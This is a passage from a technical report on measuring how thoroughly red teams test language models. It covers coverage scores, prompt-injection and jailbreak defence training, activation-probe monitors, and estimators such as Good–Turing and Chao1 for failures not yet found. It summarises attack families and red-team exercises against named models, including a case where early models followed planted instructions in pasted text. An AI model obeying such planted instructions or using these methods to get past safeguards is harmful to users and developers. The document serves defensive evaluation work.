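4. Count the distinct failures in each selection, with a separate count for the hidden family.
5. Repeat the process with each of the other families hidden.

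Random choice would pick ten prompts from the hidden family on average, so if the team picks only five using the coverage score, the score is making it less likely to find the attacks it most needs to find. The table lists the other methods the team should compare with coverage, and what the team would learn if coverage beat each one.

| Method | How it chooses prompts | What a win for coverage would show |
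|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Draws from the whole pool | The score contains some useful information |
| Text embeddings | Repeatedly takes the prompt furthest from those already chosen | The target model's activations add something to meaning |
| Taxonomy labels | Takes one prompt from each category in turn | The clusters capture distinctions that the labels miss |

Under the taxonomy method, prompts from the hidden family would get the closest remaining label or "other".

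Since the team has already run every prompt, it can also assemble thousands of suites without any new runs and test whether coverage correlates with the number of failures. Each suite should have 120 prompts, but the number of clusters they cover should vary between suites, say 10, 20, 40 or 60. The suites should also have similar prompt lengths and a similar mix of families, because otherwise those with high coverage might produce more failures by containing more of the strongest attacks.

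Counting distinct failures matters because it can lead to different conclusions than measuring success rates. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from the red-teaming system ASPIRE for three defences against prompt injection. The defence that caused the largest drop in attack success rate removed 12.5% of the unique vulnerabilities, while another removed 18.8%. None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

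The budget also affects the comparison. In the AutoPI experiment described earlier, trying every technique was 4 techniques ahead of rewriting one template after 100 attempts per scenario, and 11 ahead at the end, so it makes sense to report results at several budgets.

### How many suites are enough?

A correlation from a few suites is very uncertain. The standard approach is to convert the correlation r to

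z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

then calculate z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of suites, and convert the two ends back. With 20 suites and an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.77, which includes both a negligible relationship and a strong one. With 100 suites it runs from 0.34 to 0.63.

This formula assumes that the suites are independent, but thousands of suites drawn from one pool reuse the same prompts, so its interval would be much too narrow. The number of hidden families is a better guide to how much evidence the team has. If coverage were no better than random choice, either coverage or random choice would win in at least 10 of the 12 families about 4% of the time, and in at least 9 about 15% of the time. Coverage would therefore need to win in at least 10 families to meet the usual 5% standard.

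The simulation only tests methods on attacks that somebody has already written, so the last stage should involve writing new ones, as in the test proposed earlier for sparse features. The same people or attacker model would write an equal number of prompts for each method's list of gaps, without knowing which method produced the list. This stage takes far more work than the simulation, so it is only worth running for methods that have already beaten random choice.

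### Ranking known attacks

Wei and colleagues tested RACC on two ranking tasks. For the first, they built pools in which half the prompts were valid, meaning new harmful requests, and the rest were paraphrases or harmless instructions. They divided each pool into batches and ranked them by how much each would raise the coverage of a fixed starting suite. For the second task, they used pools of SorryBench attacks, 70% of which had failed, and ranked them the same way. The table shows the results after selecting half of the batches, averaged over three models.

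| Result at the halfway point | RACC, single directions | RACC, combinations | RACC, all six criteria | Neuron criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid share, SorryBench | 0.747 | 0.660 | 0.700 | 0.253 |
| Valid share, ORBench | 0.655 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.376 |
| Successful attacks | 113.7 | 115.3 | 110.3 | 88.7 |
| Harm categories reached | 38.1 | 37.4 | 37.3 | 33.1 |

These tests compare RACC only with neuron criteria. Random choice would give a valid share of about 0.5, since half of each pool was valid. The best RACC result on SorryBench is about 0.25 above chance, which is half its lead over the neuron criteria.

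The neuron criteria did much worse than chance, probably because harmless instructions raise neuron scores, as they did in the controlled suites. Selecting the batches that the neuron criteria ranked in the bottom half would have given a valid share of 0.747 on SorryBench, the same as RACC's best result. On ORBench it would have given 0.624, slightly below RACC. A more useful baseline would remove near-duplicates with text embeddings and harmless prompts with a classifier, without using the model's activations.

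RACC did better in the attack pools. The area under the curve of successes found was 0.663 for all six RACC criteria together and 0.561 for the neuron criteria, compared with about 0.5 expected for a random order. RACC's lead over the neuron criteria varied between models, from 147 successes against 112 on Vicuna to 81 against 72 on Llama 2.

The category result is less impressive because every batch came from a single category. A team with the labels could take one batch from each category in turn, and no method can reach new categories faster than that.

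Wei and colleagues already had all these attacks and knew which ones had worked. Their results suggest that RACC could help a team that has more attacks than it can run, because computing the score only requires processing each prompt, without generating and judging a response. The results don't show that RACC helps find attacks missing from the pool.

### Training attacks and later robustness

Damianakis and Psounis collected evidence that defences trained on a narrow range of attacks remain weak against others. In one of their examples, He, Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to resist prompt injection, using fixed attack templates and attacks from an automated attacker (*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, 2026). The automated attacks clustered around two templates. After training, the success rate of one unseen family of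 attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

With 420 test cases, that is an increase from 108 successes to 129. If the two results came from independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time. The same training lowered the average success rate over five test families from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the success rate of an adaptive attack from 57.5% to 40.0%. However, two of the five families use the templates on which the automated attacks had clustered, so the fall in the average may overstate how well the defence generalised. The results are consistent with a defence that improved mainly against attacks like those in its training data, but they are weak evidence that narrow training made the model worse elsewhere.

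He and colleagues then rewarded the attacker for new strategies. A language model describes the strategy behind each attack, and an algorithm represents that description as a combination of a few basic strategies learned from earlier attacks. A judge rates how well the basic strategies explain the attack, from 1 to 5, and the reward is

1 − (rating − 1)/4

An attack gets no reward if the earlier strategies explain it completely, and the full reward if they barely explain it. Every 50 training steps, the method adds successful attacks rated 1 or 2 to its collection and relearns the basic strategies, so that repeating a discovery is no longer rewarded. Unlike the distance between embeddings, this reward is meant to ignore new wordings of an old strategy.

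The researchers tested the reward by training a new defence on the attacks from each 50-step phase and measuring how vulnerable it was to an attack family it hadn't seen.

| Attacker | Success of unseen family, first phase | Success of unseen family, fifth phase |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity reward | 20% | 25% |
| Diversity reward | 50% | 20% |

The rate fell from 50% to 20% in the run with the reward, but the run without it started at 20%, and the two ended only five percentage points apart. All four rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests a small test set, so the final gap might amount to one or two cases.

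He and colleagues found a larger difference between training on fixed templates and training on attacks from their rewarded attacker. The average attack success rate across the five test families was 26.0% with the templates and 4.19% with the rewarded attacker's attacks. But those attacks had all worked on the undefended model, so they were stronger as well as more varied. Another table in the paper reports the same 4.19%, with the same rate of completed user tasks, for a differently trained model, so one of the entries may be a mistake.

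A better experiment would hold the number of training examples fixed and vary only their coverage. According to Damianakis and Psounis, *Adversarial Déjà Vu* did this for jailbreaks and found that robustness to unseen attacks improved as the training data covered more attack skills. A paper by He and colleagues cites the same work as evidence that later jailbreaks often reuse and recombine earlier strategies. If so, an attack family that a red team holds out for validation may be less new than it appears. The team should check which of the family's techniques remain in the reference set, and report results separately for families whose techniques are all absent.

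Damianakis and Psounis also cite an example from Anthropic, in which training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted. So narrow training can create a weakness as well as leave one in place, although this was an observation during development, not a controlled comparison. Damianakis and Psounis didn't train a defence on their own attacks, so it isn't yet clear whether training on AutoPI's wider range of techniques would make a model more robust.

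### When a missing kind matters

Whether a gap in training data hurts a defence depends on how much the defence can learn from neighbouring examples. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured this for activation probes, small classifiers that monitor a model by reading its activations. The study removed a whole kind of conversation from the training data and then tested the probe's accuracy on that kind, which is close to what a red team needs. However, it did not vary the kinds of attack or measure the model's robustness.

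The table shows the results for three probes. The gain is the improvement in AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

| What the probe detects | Kinds of conversation | Median samples for half the gain | Gain kept without the tested kind, synthetic data | Gain kept without the tested kind, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 4 | 22 | 95% | 95% |
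| Harmful replies | 4 | 22 | 90% | 76% |
| Replies that follow the user's instruction | 6 | 164 | About 67% | 51% |

Removing one kind of example made almost no difference to the high-stakes probe but reduced the instruction probe's gain by up to half. Individual kinds were similarly hard to learn for all three probes, which needed only about 7 to 11 synthetic samples of the tested kind alone to reach half the gain. The instruction probe needed more data overall because training on one kind helped it little with the others.

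Checkervarty offers a rough way to predict this in advance. Let K be the number of kinds and T the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the rest. The number of mixed samples needed to match one sample of the right kind is then approximately

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

For high-stakes situations, K is 4 and T is 0.98, so the formula gives an R of about 1.1, and the kinds are nearly interchangeable. For instructions, K is 6 and T is 0.80, so it gives an R of 3. The measured value was about 5, so the formula is only a rough guide.

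A red team could apply the same idea to clusters by training a defence on attacks from one cluster and measuring how well the defence resists attacks from the others. If the protection carries over to neighbouring clusters, adding training examples to those that have none is a low priority. If it doesn't, the team should write examples for every cluster, but perhaps only a few for each.

The study also tested training data generated by an automated red-teaming loop. This data improved AUROC over the starting probes by 0.12 for the instruction probe and by less than 0.01 for the harmful-reply probe. It never beat the best data produced by asking a language model for examples. For this kind of defence, listing the kinds of conversation to include can help more than searching for difficult ones.

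### Evidence on finding new failures

There is less evidence on whether coverage leads red teams to failures they would otherwise miss. Damianakis and Psounis cite one supporting result, again from ASPIRE. A search that only explored had a lower success rate than one that only refined successful attacks (40.0% compared with 45.5%), but it found 81 unique vulnerabilities rather than 24. ASPIRE counts a vulnerability as unique if its combination of consequence, method and environment is new, so the 81 could be far fewer distinct failures under the same-fix rule.

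They also cite a Google DeepMind result that doesn't depend on counting cells. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use a technique that fakes a turn in the conversation. The general attacker had evidently failed to find many working attacks of that kind. This is good evidence that directing a search at one region can reveal failures that a broad search misses. But the technique was already known, so the result doesn't show that a coverage score would have directed the search to it.

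Coverage and failures can also come apart, as they did on GPT-OSS-20B in the comparison by Munshi and colleagues.

Two further experiments by Wei and colleagues are relevant here, although neither counts new failures. Both kept suites at 100 prompts, so size can't explain the results. In one, increasing the number of harm categories in a suite from two to ten raised the average RACC score by 52%, but the neuron average by only 1%. This suggests that RACC can distinguish a broad suite from a narrow one when the reference set includes the relevant categories.

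In the other experiment, Wei and colleagues built the calibration set from just two harm categories, then scored suites that covered either the same two categories or two different ones. The suites with different categories scored 25% lower on average. They present this as a strength because it shows that RACC measures the concepts it was calibrated on. For a team looking for new failures, it is a serious weakness, since prompts about subjects missing from the calibration set score lower than additional prompts about subjects already in it.

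The boundary criterion is meant to reward unusual prompts, but it fell by 43%, more than any of the other five criteria. One possible reason is that it counts clusters with a distant prompt, and prompts on two unfamiliar subjects may be nearest to only a few clusters.

In the hidden-family test, a team that chose prompts by RACC score might therefore select fewer than the ten hidden prompts that random choice would find. Until this test shows otherwise, a team that uses coverage to plan its testing should choose some of its prompts at random.

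## Estimating what remains unfound and reporting the result

A red team can count the failures it found, but readers also want to know how many it missed. Ecologists face the same problem when they sample insects in a forest and want to estimate how many species they haven't caught. They rely on the species that appear only once or twice, because common species turn up in almost any sample and so carry little information about the missing ones.

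### The Good–Turing estimate

The unseen mass is the chance that the next draw is of a kind that hasn't appeared yet. Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated it as

unseen mass ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of draws and f₁ is the number of kinds drawn exactly once. To see why this works, take one draw out of the sample at random and check whether its kind appears among the rest. It doesn't if that kind was a one-off, which has a probability of f₁/n. The estimate is slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n.

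Suppose a red team has 200 successful attacks, which its counting rule groups into 40 distinct failures, 12 of which appear only once. The unseen mass, which is the chance that the next success reveals a new failure, is about 12/200, or 6%. The team should therefore expect to find the next new failure after about 17 more successes. If the 200 successes took 1,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new failure is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. A report should state whether its estimate is per success or per attempt.

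The Chao1 formula estimates the total number of failures, including those not yet found:

Chao1 = S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

Here S is the number of distinct failures found and f₂ is the number seen twice. In the example, Chao1 gives 40 + 0.995 × 144/12, or about 52, so at least 12 failures probably remain unfound. This is an estimated lower bound, because a sample can't show how many extremely rare failures exist. The second-order jackknife, another ecological estimator, is roughly S + 2f₁ − f₂ and gives 58.

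### The margin of error

Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, give a margin for the Good–Turing estimate that holds however common or rare the kinds are. With probability at least 1 − δ, the unseen mass exceeds f₁/n by no more than

(1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ) / n)

and falls short of it by no more than this margin plus 1/n. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is about 36 percentage points for 200 draws and 5 for 10,000. The team's estimate of 6% is therefore compatible with any unseen mass from 0 to 42%. A margin of one point would take about 255,000 draws.

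This guarantee is conservative. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error is at most about 0.618/n, so the typical error for 200 draws is at most about 5.6 percentage points. That is still almost as large as the estimate.

Estimates for single clusters are even less reliable. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) groups a language model's answers by meaning. In its simple model, where a few meanings are common and the rest are rare, if there are more than four meanings, ten answers will probably miss at least one. Ten successful attacks in a cluster can likewise miss rare kinds of attack.

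### Software testing as species discovery

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each input corresponds to an insect in the ecologist's sample, and its species is the path it takes through the program. If no input has crashed the program, f₁/n also estimates an upper limit on the chance that the next input will crash it, because a crash would belong to an unseen species.

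In one example, a fuzzer tested an image library for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them exactly once and 70 exactly twice. From these counts, the Good–Turing estimate was one new path per 142,000 inputs, and the Chao1 estimate was about 6,370 paths in total. Chao1 is meant as a lower bound, but this estimate was about 18% higher than the one at the end of the week, when the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408.

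Earlier, the error had gone the other way. Just before six hours, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000, and then it rose sharply. The fuzzer builds new inputs from old ones that reached new paths, so one discovery can suddenly make many others easier. Böhme's estimators assume the chance of drawing each species stays roughly constant. He found that the bias shrinks as discoveries slow down, but a red team with a few hundred successes may never reach that point.

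The estimates also apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. For example, if a red team writes only in English, f₁/n gives it no information about failures in Korean.

### The chance that a user meets an unseen defect

*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same fraction to users instead of a fuzzer. If each draw is a real user's encounter, f₁/n estimates how often users will encounter defects that testing missed. A defect on the sign-in screen then counts for more than a defect in an obscure menu. The result is a probability per user only if n includes users who encountered no defect.

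This estimate is conservative only on average, although the paper calls it a conservative upper bound. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the average estimate was 29.3% and the average true value was 27.7%. The estimate was at or above the true value in only 53% of samples, so a developer who needs a reliable upper limit still has to add a margin.

The bound doesn't account for how severe the defects are. It requires users drawn from the same population and a fixed version of the software. It also requires data on how many users encountered each defect, which public bug lists rarely record because most people don't report a bug that is already listed.

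The paper also argues that the bound covers defects hidden behind other defects, but this holds only until the developer fixes the defects hiding them. Suppose half of all users hit a known defect that hides another. The known defect appears many times in the sample, so f₁/n could be close to zero, yet after the developer fixes it, the software could still fail for half of its users.

### Why red teaming breaks the assumptions

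Attackers learn from their results, which can bias the estimate f₁/n. When a tester finds a working attack and tries a variation on it, a failure seen once becomes a failure seen twice, which lowers the estimate without any search for new failures. Running each prompt several times and counting every success has the same effect. Rewarding an attacker for novelty raises the estimate. Böhme excludes testing tools that seek a new path with every input, because every path would then appear only once and f₁/n would stay at 100% however long the testing lasted.

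The model often changes during testing. Once a developer patches a failure, it can't recur, so the counts combine results from several versions of the model. Real attackers also differ from testers, so if 6% of the testers' next successes would be new, the share among real attackers could be much higher or lower.

The grouping of failures can change the answer most of all. The table regroups the same 200 successes.

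| Grouping | Distinct failures | Seen once | Seen twice | Unseen mass | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 12 | 6 | 6% | 52 |
| Merge the one-off failures into pairs | 34 | 0 | 12 | 0% | 34 |
| Split each failure seen twice | 46 | 24 | 0 | 12% | 321 |

The last row uses the version of Chao1 for f₂ = 0, which replaces f₁²/(2f₂) with f₁(f₁ − 1)/2. This is another reason to fix the counting rule in advance.

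### Partial repairs

The simplest solution is to reserve part of the budget for a fixed sample. The team freezes the model, the attacker and the counting rule, draws prompts independently, and calculates f₁/n from those prompts alone. The rest of the testing can be adaptive.

Another option is to use several independent teams and treat each team as one draw. Repetition within a team then doesn't matter. If t teams find S failures between them, Q₁ of which only one team found and Q₂ of which exactly two teams found, the corresponding estimate (Chao2) is

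S + ((t − 1)/t) × Q₁² / (2Q₂)

With five teams, 40 failures found, Q₁ = 15 and Q₂ = 10, this gives an estimated total of 49 failures. The teams have to work independently. If they all start from the same public list of jailbreaks, they will find the same failures and the estimate will be too low. If each specialises in a different subject, their findings will hardly overlap and the estimate will be too high.

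Bubeck and colleagues also offer a rule for choosing which searcher to use next. For each searcher, the team counts the failures that only this searcher has found, and only once, then divides that count by the searcher's number of attempts. It adds a bonus that shrinks as the searcher makes more attempts, and picks the searcher with the highest total. A human tester with 10 such failures in 50 attempts would be chosen over an attacker model with 10 in 1,000.

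A discovery curve plots distinct failures against the number of successful attacks. The expected number of new failures in the next m successes is

F × [1 − (1 − f₁/(nF + f₁))ᵐ]

where F is the estimated number still unfound. In the running example F is 12, so another 200 successes should reveal about eight new failures. Ecologists usually extrapolate no further than double the original sample. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), which tests such estimators on word counts, finds that those driven by one-off items become more variable the further ahead they predict.

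The team can check its curve by using the first half of the testing to predict the second. This can expose a bad model of the search. In Böhme's example, the predicted share of program statements reached after 15 minutes was 71.7%, but the actual share was 83.3%. But a flat curve doesn't show that few failures remain. Mitra's search over attack features levelled off with most of its cells still empty.

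### What developers disclosed in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes outside attempts to break the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours, sent over 6,500 requests, and reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks. Anthropic concluded that one was permitted use and that the other ten split a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those ten led to a working exploit, in each case with help from a weaker model.

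These details are useful, but they don't give a count of distinct failures. The ten sessions could count as one failure if grouped by technique and several if grouped by behaviour. Another company, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. If the prompts were independent, the success rate for prompts of that kind is probably below 0.05%. But the card's summary doesn't break the prompts down by kind, so readers can't tell which attacks the figure applies to.

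The card also has a section on "safeguards coverage", meaning the share of harmful examples that classifiers flag, not the range of attacks that testers tried. For ordinary harmful requests, the card lists 16 policy areas and seven languages. That list would be a usable reference set if the card also gave the number of prompts and failures for each combination of policy area and language.

OpenAI reports that it tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated red teaming. On its own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate counts failed attacks instead of successful ones, so it has the same limits as an attack success rate. Retesting old jailbreaks is worthwhile, but the Rainbow Teaming experiment showed that a model can resist nearly all the old attacks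 and still be vulnerable to new ones.

The independent evaluation *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) comes closer to what a reader needs. It specifies four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and it has three judge models vote on every apparent success. It finds that the remaining failures come mostly from attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

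Disputes over what counts as a jailbreak also continue after release. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken the model soon after its June 2026 launch, and that Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak. A published counting rule would at least let outsiders judge such claims by the same standard.

### A report template

A coverage score needs an interval, which is better estimated by resampling the reference set, repeating the clustering with different seeds and recalculating coverage each time. Resampling the test suite instead would make the interval too low, because a resampled suite can lose clusters but cannot gain any. Success rates within clusters also need intervals, since many clusters will have only a few prompts.

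Publicly naming the untested clusters could help attackers, so a developer can give the full list to outside auditors and publish only their number and broad subjects.

The example entries below are invented, except that the last row continues the example of 200 successes.

| Item | What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Model version, system prompt, safeguards and test dates | One version, unchanged for two weeks |
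| Reference set | Sources, size without duplicates, known exclusions | 6,400 prompts from five datasets, English only |
| Representation | Embedding model, or layer and token position | Text embeddings of one-sentence summaries |
| Clustering settings | Algorithm, number of clusters, distance limit, seeds | K-means, 80 clusters, 99th percentile, 20 seeds |
| Stability | Agreement between runs and how often each gap recurs | Adjusted Rand index 0.81; 14 of 18 gaps recur in at least 19 runs |
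| Coverage | Share of clusters that attacks reach, with an interval | 62 of 80 (78%), interval 71–83% |
| Distinct failures by cluster | Counting rule, judge's error rates, responses per prompt, and results for each cluster | Cluster 12: 20 prompts, five successful, two distinct failures |
| Untested clusters | Subject, reason for the gap, and number of unassigned prompts | 18 clusters, three out of scope; 41 prompts unassigned |
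| Baselines | Novel failures from equal numbers of prompts chosen by other methods | Coverage 9, random choice 7, taxonomy labels 9 |
| Unfound failures | Failures seen once and twice, estimates, margin, and broken assumptions | 12 once, 6 twice; unseen mass 6% (0–42%); Chao1 52; attackers adapted |
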